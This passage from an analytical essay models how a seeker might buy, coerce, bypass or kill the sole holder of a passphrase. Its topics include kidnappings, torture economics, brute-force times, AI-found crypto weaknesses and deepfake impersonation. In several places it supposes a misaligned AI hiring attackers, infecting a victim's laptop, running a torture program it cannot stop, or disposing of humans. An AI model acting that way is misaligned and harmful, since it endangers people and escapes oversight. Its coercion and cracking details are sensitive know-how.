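The organisers of an attack do not have to go near the victim. CertiK describes organisers who choose the target, buy the data and launder the money, while young men recruited through messaging apps carry out the attack for a fixed fee. Batycka, in *France hit by 40+ crypto kidnappings as "wrench attacks" surge*, reports on a French police memo about organisers who work from abroad. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that French police arrested four people in September 2026 over a series of such attacks, and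 suspect three of them of directing the crimes over social media from their prison cells.

A misaligned AI with money and internet access could in principle do what those prisoners did, since none of the organisers' tasks requires a body. It would still depend on the people it hired, who might botch the job, keep the passphrase for themselves or talk to the police. By mid-2026, French prosecutors had made about 200 arrests in cases of this kind.

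### Threatening someone else

A seeker who worries that hurting Mara would make her forget the passphrase can threaten someone she loves instead, such as her brother. He does not know the passphrase, so the seeker can hurt him without risking that he forgets it.

In the March attack near Paris, one of the three men held a knife to the wife to make her husband pay, according to Clubic. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) describes an attack near Le Mans two months earlier, in which five men held a couple and their three children at home for 40 minutes to get an access code. Police detained seven suspects in November.

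Attackers also go after relatives who live elsewhere. *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault* (Garcia, 2026) reports five arrests over an attack in which the suspects allegedly doused an influencer's father with petrol. Chainalysis found that relatives or acquaintances were the targets in 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France the share was over 40%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*. CertiK suggests that relatives are often easier to find, have more predictable routines and take fewer precautions than the holder.

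Bank robbers used this method, the tiger kidnap, before digital money existed. On 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two Northern Bank officials, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan. They held Ward's family at gunpoint, took McMullan's wife away, and told both men to go to work as usual the next day. That evening, the two officials let the gang into the bank's Belfast headquarters. The robbers left with about £26.5 million, and the hostages survived.

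The robbers did not have to break into the vault, and they had a good reason to keep both officials safe until the money was out. That reason did not apply to the families, who were useful to the gang only as hostages. If Mara cares about her brother as much as herself, her disagreement payoff still includes the harm of 50 when the seeker hurts him instead of her.

### Killing someone for what they know

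Some of those who seek out a secret's holder want to kill them. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists with reported links to the country's nuclear programme. In November 2020, a shooting near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for the killings. In June 2025, Israel openly killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in air strikes.

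These scientists had colleagues, students and written records, so killing them could not erase what they knew. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that the 2025 killings had set Iran's programme back by years. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued that strikes could not destroy the knowledge Iran had built up over decades. Both may be right, because a programme loses years of future work when an experienced scientist dies, even if every document survives.

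The comparison is worrying for Mara, because Israel thought it worth killing people whose knowledge others shared, and nobody shares hers. But Israel was attacking an enemy's weapons programme and had much less to fear from the courts than the fraudster does.

A seeker might also kill Mara to stop a rival from getting the passphrase. Suppose two companies want what is in the vault and she is about to sell to one of them. Competition between buyers would normally help her, but the losing company can keep the vault shut for good by killing her.

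### The dead man's switch

Someone who fears being silenced can set up a dead man's switch, which releases information automatically if they die or stop checking in. In 2013, the journalist Glenn Greenwald said that Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency, had made such a plan. Several people held encrypted copies of the documents and would get access to them if anything happened to him. The idea was to give the US government a reason to keep him alive.

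The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Snowden should worry more about people who wanted the documents released, such as a hostile government, because they now had a motive to kill him.

A switch can move the danger from one enemy to another. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that exposure would do the fraudster 80 units of harm, that there is a 40% chance Mara will reveal the proof, and that the risk of punishment for killing her is equivalent to 20 units of harm. Leaving her alone does the fraudster 32 units of harm on average, so he or she is better off killing her. Mara then sets up a switch that has a 90% chance of publishing the proof if she dies. Killing her would now do the fraudster 92 units of harm on average, so the fraudster leaves her alone.

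But the fraudster has a rival who would gain 60 if the proof came out. Without the switch, the rival gains nothing by killing Mara. With it, killing her is worth 34 to the rival, compared with 24 for waiting to see whether she talks.

A switch has other weaknesses. It needs a copy of the proof, or of the passphrase that unlocks it, so Mara's secret is no longer unique, and a seeker who finds the copy may be able to read or delete it. The switch may also go off by mistake if she spends a week in hospital and misses her check-in. It deters only people who know about it and believe it works, so she has to tell the fraudster about it, and the rival may hear of it too.

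Mara can reduce the danger Schneier described by choosing who receives the proof. If it goes to a prosecutor instead of the newspapers, a rival who wants a public scandal has less to gain from her death. She would still have to guess correctly who her enemies are and what each of them wants.

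## The view that an AI could do without the holder

A seeker pays Mara or hurts her because he needs her to reach the vault. On the third position, a capable AI would soon find another way to get what it wanted. It would then gain little from her help and have no need to coerce her.

### Why people are rarely the most efficient solution

Yudkowsky and Soares make the general argument in If Anyone Builds It with a deliberately odd example, a superintelligence that wants symmetry. An optimist might expect the AI to keep people because they have symmetrical bodies and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the atoms in a human body could form something far more symmetrical. Even if the AI's idea of symmetry happened to favour humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and dispense with everyone else. It would also keep the clones in whatever conditions took the fewest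 resources. Hens are still people's best source of eggs, yet egg producers who care mainly about output keep many of them in miserable conditions. Some hens live better because somebody with influence cares about hens as well as eggs.

An AI that needs people may stop needing them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the same online supplement, points out that a human and an AI playing chess together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone. If an AI wanted varied opinions, it could design minds that differ from one another more than people do.

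An AI could do without living people even if the information it wanted was about them and came from them. An AI that valued its own history could preserve human brains in amber or store the arrangement of their atoms in a digital file, according to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*. The most plausible way Yudkowsky and Soares can think of for humanity to live on is that distant aliens buy a copy of the file and run it.

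An AI could easily store a six-word passphrase, but it would have to get the words first. The symmetry example fits Mara poorly because countless arrangements of matter are symmetrical, while only one string of words opens this vault. If Mara picked the words at random, never wrote them down and left no other trace of them, even an extremely intelligent AI could not deduce them.

The argument applies better if the AI wants to open the vault only as a means to something else. An AI that wants money can earn or steal it elsewhere. If it wants proof of the fraud, it may find the same payments in a bank's records. If it wants to destroy the proof, it can delete the encrypted files and their backups without the passphrase, although Mara might still remember what they contained.

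Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, whatever anyone knows. The holder would not be safe from such an AI just because it didn't need her. A weaker AI that wanted only the vault might ignore her.

### What a cheaper way in does to Mara

In the earlier example, the vault was worth 100 to the seeker, force had an expected payoff of 60, and Mara ended up with −5. Let *c* be the cost of the cheapest way in that avoids her. The seeker prefers that way to force if

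100 − *c* > 60,

which means that *c* has to be below 40. Mara then has no reason to believe a threat of force. Her price is half of *c*, as it was when the seeker could not use force, so it shrinks towards nothing as the AI's independence, in Mohseni's sense, grows.

Mara may therefore be better off facing an AI that is good at getting round locks than a thief who isn't, although the AI will pay her very little. But the threshold of 40 is probably too high. If a seeker can still get round the lock after violence fails, *c* has to fall below about 14 before force stops being worthwhile. A seeker that is breaking in without her help may also want to keep Mara from interfering until it finishes, as a thief who has just learned the passphrase would.

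### Guessing the passphrase

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and a computer can run through them almost instantly. The PIN protects a bank card because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong attempts. A thief with three attempts at a random PIN has a 0.03% chance of guessing it.

A seeker that has copied the encrypted vault faces no such limit, because it can test guesses on its own machines. In 2013, Edward Snowden told the filmmaker Laura Poitras to assume that her adversary could make a trillion guesses a second. Withstanding that takes a very large number of possibilities. One common method is to roll five dice for each word of a passphrase and look up the result in a list of 7,776 words, one for every possible roll. Six words chosen this way have 7,776⁶, or about 2.2 × 10²³, possible combinations. On average, a guesser finds the right one halfway through, after

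(2.2 × 10²³) ÷ 2 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹ seconds,

which is about 3,500 years.

| Secret, chosen at random | Possible values | Average time at a trillion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 5 billionths of a second |
| Four words | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 30 minutes |
| Five words | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 165 days |
| Six words | 2.2 × 10²³ | 3,500 years |
| Seven words | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 27 million years |

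These times also depend on how much computing each guess takes. If the vault's designers chose a hash that takes a million times as long to calculate, even four words would last about 58 years. An AI with a thousand times as many computers could cut the time for six words to three and a half years, but it would have to pay for them. Choosing which combinations to try first doesn't help, because every combination is equally likely.

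A large quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations faster, would help more. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, takes a number of steps that grows with the square root of the number of possibilities. For six words it needs about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, which would take nearly 12 years at a thousand steps a second. A seventh word would multiply that time by 88.

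All of this assumes that the words were picked by rolling dice. People choose names, dates, song lyrics and runs of neighbouring keys, and they tend to put the capital letter at the start and the digits at the end. A guesser tries the most popular choices first, using lists of passwords that have leaked from other sites. Joseph Bonneau (2012), in *The Science of Guessing*, studied the passwords of nearly 70 million Yahoo users and estimated that they resisted this kind of attack about as well as a random choice from a million possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, trying a million possibilities would take a millionth of a second, and even with the slow hash it would take only one second.

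Length can be misleading for the same reason. A six-word line from a poem is easier to guess than six random words, because a guesser with a billion published sentences on file has only a billion possibilities to try. An AI that has read Mara's messages could start with the poets she quotes.

### What AI broke in 2026

An AI could also look for a flaw in the encryption itself, and in 2026 AI systems began to find some. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack.

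The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of the kind that would scramble the files in Mara's vault. Standard AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a weakened version with seven. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) sees no threat to AES. He suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than the attack it found.

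On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems about module lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new US encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. As the lattice's degree, one measure of the lattice, increases, the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But both standards fix the degree at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

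CIRG expects the attack to improve, perhaps soon, but does not know whether better versions will threaten the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry could introduce mistakes. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

Another discovery may matter more, but the public knows little about it. On 2 December, US agencies warned of recent findings that affect some encryption already in use. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms, but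 he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces the warnings to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. He notes that the day after the warnings, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a method widely used for signatures and for agreeing on keys.

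A rumour that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, which protects much online banking, did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. In September, an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help break a much smaller, 896-bit RSA key. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, thinks it would take a miracle for all of today's cryptography to survive AI unscathed.

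None of the published results would open a file encrypted with AES and a passphrase of six random words. Mara's digital money is more exposed because its safety also depends on signatures. The owner of a bitcoin signs each payment with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An AI that could calculate the private key from the public one could take the money without opening the vault or learning that Mara exists. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the key, but no result published by early December 2026 makes this practical on existing machines.

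### Going round the lock

Attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography, according to an expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. They attack the software and equipment that implement it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can find and exploit software flaws by itself, which makes such attacks more accessible to an AI.

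Mara's hosting company cannot open the vault, but it may supply the page where she types the passphrase. An AI that altered that page, or infected her laptop, could record the passphrase the next time she logged in. The thieves who robbed Bybit similarly tampered with the software its signers used. An AI with this plan would need Mara healthy, free and unsuspecting until she next opened the vault, so threatening her or offering her money would spoil it.

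Other locks have a limit on guesses that an attacker can remove. The programmer Stefan Thomas forgot the password to an encrypted drive that holds the keys to 7,002 bitcoins. The drive allows only ten guesses. In 2023, the company Unciphered showed the magazine Wired that it could get round the limit on that model of drive. Someone with this method would not need Thomas to remember the password if it was weak enough to guess.

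An attacker may not have to guess the PIN for an ordinary bank account. The bank can issue a new PIN without knowing the old one, and an AI that controlled the bank's records could move the money without a PIN. Nobody can reset Mara's vault this way.

An AI could make the furnace technician's skill unnecessary by buying a new furnace with sensors. The technician would still know something nobody else knew, but no seeker would have a use for it.

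### Working the secret out from other evidence

Someone who hides a painting has to travel, and may hire a van, buy packing materials and carry a phone that records its location. An AI could combine these traces. Suppose it narrows the search to 20 buildings and pays 1 to search each. It will find the painting after 10.5 searches on average, so the person who hid it can charge only about 5 for the location.

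Language models are already good at drawing such conclusions from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as their location, income and sex. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains of waiting at a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The study scored the models against answers from people who had read the same comments closely, so the score mostly measures how well a model matches a careful reader. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers.

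Models can also work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew their real names. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to name almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

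The agent did less well with 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It named 9 of them correctly and 2 wrongly, although the researchers judged the matches by hand and could not fully verify them. They also warn that the Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people, since users who link to their real names may not care much about anonymity. A harder test used a different method to match accounts across Reddit's film forums. The system found only 2.8% of those matches when its answers had to be 99% accurate.

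A skilled investigator would also notice the clues in these experiments, but the models make investigation cheaper, so a seeker can afford to investigate thousands of people. This is mostly bad for Mara, because an AI could sift through her organisation's public writing and conclude that she alone holds the passphrase. That would raise *q*, the chance that makes attacking her worthwhile. The same methods would not reveal the passphrase itself if she chose it at random. Neither experiment asked a model to recover something that its subject had never written down or hinted at.

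### Passing as the holder

A seeker that cannot get Mara's secret may still be able to take her place. To clone a voice, developers train a model on recordings of many speakers until it can separate what people say from how they sound. The model then converts a short sample of a new voice into numbers that describe its sound, and uses them to speak any text in that voice. In 2023, Microsoft researchers described a system, VALL-E, that needed only a three-second sample. Video cloning similarly uses a model that learns the target's face from photographs or footage. Other software tracks the impostor's expressions through a camera and applies them to the target's face.

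In early 2024, criminals used deepfakes to steal HK$200 million (about US$25 million) from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but was persuaded by a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

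The impostor who phoned a Ferrari executive in Benedetto Vigna's voice could not say which book Vigna had recommended. A model can learn to imitate Vigna's voice from a recording, but it can't learn a book title from that recording if he never mentioned it there. A similar question might have saved Arup its money. In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase for the same purpose, so that a parent who gets a desperate call in what sounds like their child's voice can ask for it.

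A secret used in this way protects its holder directly. If Mara's colleagues always ask for something only she could tell them, an impostor cannot give orders in her name. She does not have to persuade a captor that she is worth more alive. Without such a check, an impostor would also have a reason to keep her away from her phone, since one call from her could end the fraud.

This protection covers only checks that people make. The software that guards the vault doesn't check Mara's face or voice, so a perfect clone of her would still need the passphrase. A colleague, a bank clerk or a help desk may require only a familiar voice.

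The protection also ends once someone else has the answer. The book title may appear in a text message or in a photograph of the executive's desk. An impostor who fails the question can hang up, ring Vigna in the executive's voice and ask what the book was called. A code word is even weaker if people use it more than once, because anyone who overhears it can repeat it. Asking about a different shared memory each time works until an impostor has read enough of the two people's messages to know most of what they share.

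Digital signatures solve the problem of overheard answers. Mara's phone could hold a private key and sign a fresh random number whenever a colleague wanted to check who was calling. The colleague could check the signature with her public key, without knowing her secret, and an old signature would be useless on the next call. But the signature proves only that the caller has her phone and can unlock it. If an AI broke the signature method itself, impostors could forge identity documents that pass every check. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* warns of such forgeries of digital passports and driving licences.

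Biometric Update also points out that people can replace a password after a breach, but not a face or fingerprint. A family can agree on a new code word in a minute once somebody realises a stranger knows the old one.

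## Whether force can extract a secret

In Mara's example, force works 70% of the time. If it hardly ever worked, a seeker would have to pay her or find a way to do without her. Recorded success rates for wrench attacks range from 26% to 71%, so they do not establish how well force works.

Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, use economic theory to model an interrogator who wants information and takes no pleasure in hurting people. They find that he learns surprisingly little through torture, because he cannot commit in advance to stop hurting a suspect who talks or to keep hurting one who doesn't.

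### How the model works

The interrogator holds a suspect and initially puts the chance that she is informed at μ₀ (mu). An informed suspect has a quantity *x* of information, which she can hand over in pieces of any size. Each unit she gives up raises his payoff by 1 and lowers hers by 1.

Time is divided into periods, each the longest stretch of pressure the interrogator can commit to before reconsidering, perhaps an hour or a day. At the start of each period, he demands some information from the suspect. If she gives it to him, he leaves her alone for that period. If she refuses, he hurts her, and she loses Δ (delta) while he loses *c*. His loss may be a bad conscience, the risk of prosecution or the time he could have spent on another suspect. He can check whatever she tells him, so lying helps her no more than staying silent.

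Suppose Δ and *c* are both 1, the interrogator is 80% sure the suspect is informed, and an informed suspect has 20 units. If he could commit to a plan, he would threaten 20 periods of pain for silence. An informed suspect would lose 20 whether she talked or stayed silent, and in the model she talks. He would gain 20 with probability 0.8 and lose 20 by hurting an ignorant suspect with probability 0.2, for an average gain of 12.

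An interrogator who can't commit to a plan in advance has two problems. First, a suspect who gives up one unit of information shows that she has 19 more, so he keeps threatening her for the rest. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda training manual that warned members about it, saying that the harm "would intensify to obtain additional information". Second, the longer a suspect stays silent, the more likely it seems that she knows nothing. Hurting her has drawbacks for him, so he eventually stops, and an informed suspect who understands this has a reason to stay silent until he does.

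If 80 of 100 such suspects are informed and the interrogator is prepared to hurt each suspect for at most two periods, an informed suspect who holds out for both periods loses 2, so she will give up at most 2 units to avoid that loss. But the 80 cannot all talk in the first period, because then everyone still silent would be ignorant, the interrogator would stop, and nobody would have had a second period to fear. At most 60 can talk in the first period. That leaves 20 informed and 20 ignorant suspects, and at even odds the interrogator just breaks even by continuing for one more period, in which the remaining 20 informed suspects give up 1 unit each.

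The interrogator gains 120 units in the first period and 20 in the second, but he loses 40 and then 20 by hurting suspects who stay silent. His net gain is 80 units, or 0.8 per suspect, compared with 12 per suspect if he could commit to a plan in advance. Planning for one period or for three would bring him only 0.6 per suspect.

### How long the pressure can last

With *j* periods left, the interrogator can gain at most *j*Δ from a suspect who talks now, and he loses *c* if she stays silent. Continuing is worthwhile only if the chance that she talks now is at least *c*/(*j*Δ + *c*). Each period of silence therefore lowers his suspicion, until it is too low to justify another period.

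Baliga and Ely's Theorem 2 turns this into a limit. The pressure lasts at most *K* periods, where *K* is the largest *k* for which

(1 − μ₀) × [*c*/(Δ + *c*) + *c*/(2Δ + *c*) + … + *c*/(*k*Δ + *c*)] ≤ μ₀.

If an interrogator thinks the suspect is equally likely to be informed or ignorant, and *c* equals Δ, the first two terms in the brackets are 1/2 and 1/3, which gives a left-hand side of about 0.42. Adding the third term, 1/4, raises it to about 0.54, which is more than 0.5, so *K* is 2.

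| Initial belief that she knows | Cost to the interrogator | *K* from Theorem 2 | Tighter limit from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal to Δ | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Equal to Δ | 81 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Equal to Δ | 12,365 | 9 |
| 0.5 | A tenth of Δ | About 14,400 | About 620 |

The theorem's limits are loose because they come from simplified versions of the thresholds in its proof. The original thresholds give much lower limits. When *c* equals Δ, the tighter limit equals the odds that the suspect is informed, so odds of 4 to 1 allow at most four periods.

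The value of the secret, *x*, does not appear in the formula. An interrogator will not persist longer when the vault holds more, since a silent suspect looks just as ignorant whatever it contains. The holder's protection comes from the interrogator's doubt about whether she knows the secret and from what he loses by hurting her.

Mara may have neither protection. If the seeker knows she is the only holder, μ₀ is close to 1 and the limit is very large. If the seeker is an AI, *c* may be very small. An AI might have no conscience or fear of prison, and it could question many people at once, so time spent on Mara would not keep it from questioning others. It would still have to pay the people it hired and risk exposure. But as *c* approaches zero, so does every term in the brackets, and *K* grows without bound even if the AI seriously doubts that she holds the secret.

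History suggests that doubt protects people only from interrogators who mind making mistakes. *Tortured Logic* (Schiemann, 2017) cites an estimate that the French arrested at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent during the Battle of Algiers. According to the model, an interrogator who knew those odds would begin only if he minded a period of torture no more than a fifteenth as much as the prisoner did. Schiemann also notes that more than one in five of the 119 known detainees in the CIA's interrogation programme were innocent.

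### Deadlines, harsher methods and hired torturers

*K* stays the same when periods get shorter, because Δ and *c* shrink together. If the limit is four periods, an interrogator who can commit himself for a day at a time can threaten four days of pain, but one who reconsiders every hour can threaten only four hours. Baliga and Ely show that the value of torture approaches zero as the length of the periods approaches zero.

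By this reasoning, an AI that revised its plans every second would be a poor interrogator. But it might be better than people at committing itself to a plan. Baliga and Ely consider an interrogator who hires a mild sadist who would carry on even if the suspect probably knew nothing. An informed suspect would then have no reason to wait. However, the sadist would also carry on when there was nothing left to learn, and the employer could dismiss him as soon as the suspect stayed silent, so the suspect would again have a reason to wait. An AI could perhaps avoid both problems with a program that it could not switch off and that stopped as soon as someone entered the right passphrase. Mara would have to believe that the program worked that way.

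In the model, a deadline guarantees the interrogator something, whereas without one he may get nothing, but it also lowers the most he can get. Suppose he has to open a vault before the holder's colleagues miss her on Monday morning. If he starts the pressure on Friday, giving in exposes her to a whole weekend of further demands. If he starts on Sunday night, little time remains for more demands, so she can give up a little and expect the ordeal to end. The interrogator in the model therefore waits until near the deadline, and once he starts he has to continue until it arrives.

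Having a harsher method available can also backfire on an interrogator. Suppose that two periods remain, and that his usual method inflicts 1 unit of harm on the suspect per period while a harsher one inflicts 3. Using the harsher method is also worse for him, so he reserves it for people he knows have information. If the suspect talks in the first period, she gives up information worth 1 unit to her, proves that she knows something, and then has to give up another 3 units' worth to avoid the harsher method. If she stays silent, she loses only 2 units, so she stays silent. She might have talked if the usual method had been his only one.

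### Secrets that are all or nothing

These results assume that the suspect can reveal information in pieces. A passphrase is close to the opposite case, in which anything less than the whole secret is worthless. Baliga and Ely treat that case as an extension, using the example of a combination that defuses a bomb.

Suppose that losing the secret would harm the suspect by 20 units and a period of torture would harm her by 1. In the last period, she would rather suffer 1 than lose 20, so the interrogator does not torture her, because he would lose *c* and gain nothing. In the period before that, she knows that no more pain will follow, so the same reasoning applies. It also applies to every earlier period, so he never begins. Torture is worthless to him whenever one period of it hurts the suspect less than losing the secret would.

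That is encouraging for someone who guards a passphrase, but the reasoning works only if the interrogation has a last period. A deadline can provide one, and so can doubt about whether the holder knows the secret, because a doubtful interrogator who keeps hearing nothing eventually gives up. With no deadline and no doubt, both sides may expect the holder to give in tomorrow. Enduring today's pain would then delay disclosure by only a day, so she may as well talk now. The seeker's certainty that Mara is the only holder can therefore remove this protection too.

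In the example, Mara would lose at most a job worth 20 by opening the vault, while force would harm her by 50, so she should talk as soon as she believes the threat. Baliga and Ely, by contrast, assume that the suspect loses as much by giving up the information as the interrogator gains. A person who knows where friends are hiding has much more to lose by talking than Mara does, but she too would have more to lose if she expected the seeker to kill her once the vault was open.

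Part of a passphrase is useful to a seeker who has copied the encrypted vault, though not to one who has to type the passphrase in at the login screen. If Mara reveals two of her six random words and their positions, the average time needed to guess the passphrase using the copied vault falls from about 3,500 years to 30 minutes.

Baliga and Ely also ask whether money would work better than pain. Suppose the law rules out force and a buyer can credibly promise only a small sum at a time. Each period, he offers that sum for a small piece of information. The suspect accepts if the payment at least makes up for what she loses by revealing the piece, and if either side breaks off, the other loses very little. Given enough time, the buyer does as well as he would with an enforceable contract. Talking doesn't expose the suspect to the ratchet effect, because he has to pay for every further piece.

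This works only if the buyer can't use force. Once a suspect starts selling, the buyer knows she has the secret. He can then threaten her for less than it would cost to pay her, because he doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. Even if he can't use force, this approach would suit the furnace technician better than Mara, because the technician could sell one lesson at a time.

### Where a passphrase departs from the models

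Schiemann's model drops some of Baliga and Ely's assumptions. It has three kinds of detainee: one who will talk under pressure, one who never will, and an innocent person with nothing to tell. The detainee cannot rule out that the interrogator is a sadist. The interrogator may fail to recognise a true answer or believe that someone who has told everything is still holding back.

Schiemann's model has eight possible outcomes, and someone is tortured in seven of them. Only two produce all the information a detainee has, and both require an interrogator who is willing to torture innocent people, because otherwise the threat would not be credible. The outcomes are not equally likely, so counting them is a poor measure of how often force works. Schiemann also estimates that a detainee tells everything and then escapes further torture in less than a quarter of the combinations of beliefs the two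 sides might hold. This estimate treats every combination as equally likely, but in reality they are not.

A passphrase removes much of the uncertainty that makes force unreliable in this model. The seeker can check any answer at once, so he won't overlook a true one or chase a false one. If he knows that Mara is the only holder, he also doesn't have to wonder whether she is innocent. Her main reason to stay silent is that she may not believe talking will end her ordeal.

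In both models, the victim weighs pain against loss. Schiemann accepts that some people talk because they have lost control of themselves, perhaps in a baseless hope that the torture will stop. For them, the reasons to hold out may not matter. Others may want to talk but be unable to remember.

### What stress does to memory

Experiments on how stress affects recall can use only mild stress. Klier and Buratto (2020), in *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, reviewed 13 studies of 962 healthy people. The volunteers learned material such as word lists or pictures. Before a later memory test, some of them put a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes, or gave a speech to strangers and did mental arithmetic aloud. Of 25 experiments, 16 found worse recall in at least some of the stressed volunteers, 2 found better recall and 7 found no difference.

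Volunteers tested straight after the stress generally did as well as those who weren't stressed, but memory losses tended to appear later, when the stress hormone cortisol had reached parts of the brain that retrieve memories. Wolf and Kluge (2017), in *Commentary: Retrieval practice protects memory against acute stress*, say that the impairment begins 20 to 30 minutes after the stress starts and lasts two or three hours. A robber who demands a passphrase in the first few minutes may therefore get it before the impairment begins, while a kidnapper who first spends an hour frightening the victim may make the passphrase harder to remember.

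Practice may help people remember under stress. In Klier and Buratto's *Does retrieval practice protect memories against the amnesic effects of stress?* (2026), 56 male students in Brazil learned the Portuguese meanings of 48 Swahili words by repeatedly testing themselves. Two days later, 30 of them went through a stress procedure, holding a hand in ice water, facing a camera and subtracting aloud. Their cortisol rose, but they remembered about as many words as the other 26.

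The experiment had no group that learned the words by rereading them, so it cannot show that self-testing made the difference. Two earlier studies found that stress still impaired recall a week after self-testing. Still, the result fits what one would expect of a passphrase Mara types every morning. Someone who memorised a passphrase three years ago and has not used it since would be more likely to forget it under threat.

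Forgetting part of a passphrase may not protect it. Suppose Mara gets one of six words wrong and the seeker has a copy of the vault. The mistake could be in any of six places, with 7,775 other words possible for each, which makes 46,650 combinations. A computer that makes a trillion guesses a second with a fast hash could test them all in less than a twentieth of a second even with a hash that takes a million times as long to calculate. With the slower hash, two wrong words would take up to 15 minutes and three up to 109 days.

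The most realistic experiments on extreme stress have studied a different kind of memory. In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) tested 861 US Navy and Marine personnel during survival training. The trainees spent about three days in a mock prison camp, short of food and sleep. Each faced a half-hour interrogation in which the interrogator could slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. Afterwards, they filled in a questionnaire about what had happened.

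Some questionnaires contained misleading questions. In one, trainees had to say whether the interrogator had allowed a phone call and describe the telephone in the room, although there had been none. Of these trainees, 98% reported a telephone, compared with 10% of those who got a neutral question. A question that implied the interrogator had a weapon raised false reports of a weapon from 3% to 27%. In another group, a researcher showed each trainee a photograph of a stranger while asking about the interrogator. Later, 91% of this group identified the wrong person as their interrogator, compared with 53% of those who had not seen the photograph. Most of the 91% chose the stranger.

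These trainees were recalling events that happened during the stress, whereas Mara learned her passphrase calmly and long before. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* notes that researchers mostly agree that stress impairs recall, but disagree about its effect on how memories form. The trainees' errors are more relevant to a captive questioned about events during a raid or kidnapping. If a seeker keeps suggesting an answer, the captive may come to sincerely believe it and repeat it.

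According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025), an earlier study led by the same psychiatrist, Charles Morgan, found that nearly seven in ten participants under high stress identified the wrong person. Participants who felt certain were right no more often than those who had doubts.

### Whether friendliness works better

Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, combined 29 laboratory experiments, mostly with American students. Researchers accused volunteers of wrongdoing and knew which of them were guilty. Some interviewers took an accusatorial approach, which starts by assuming guilt and may include refusing to accept denials or exaggerating the evidence. Others took an information-gathering approach, which relies on open questions and rapport built on respect and trust. A third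 group simply asked the volunteers whether they had done it.

The odds that a guilty volunteer confessed were 2.43 times as high with information-gathering as with simple questions. If half would confess when asked simple questions, about 71% would confess with information-gathering. Accusation produced fewer true confessions than information-gathering, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer for false confessions, whose odds were 4.41 times as high with accusation as with information-gathering.

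The experiments compared two legal styles of questioning, and nobody hurt the volunteers, so the results do not measure how well violence works. Their clearest finding also matters less for a passphrase, because a false one fails as soon as the seeker tries it. False answers are a much bigger problem for a seeker who wants Mara to name the people she has talked to.

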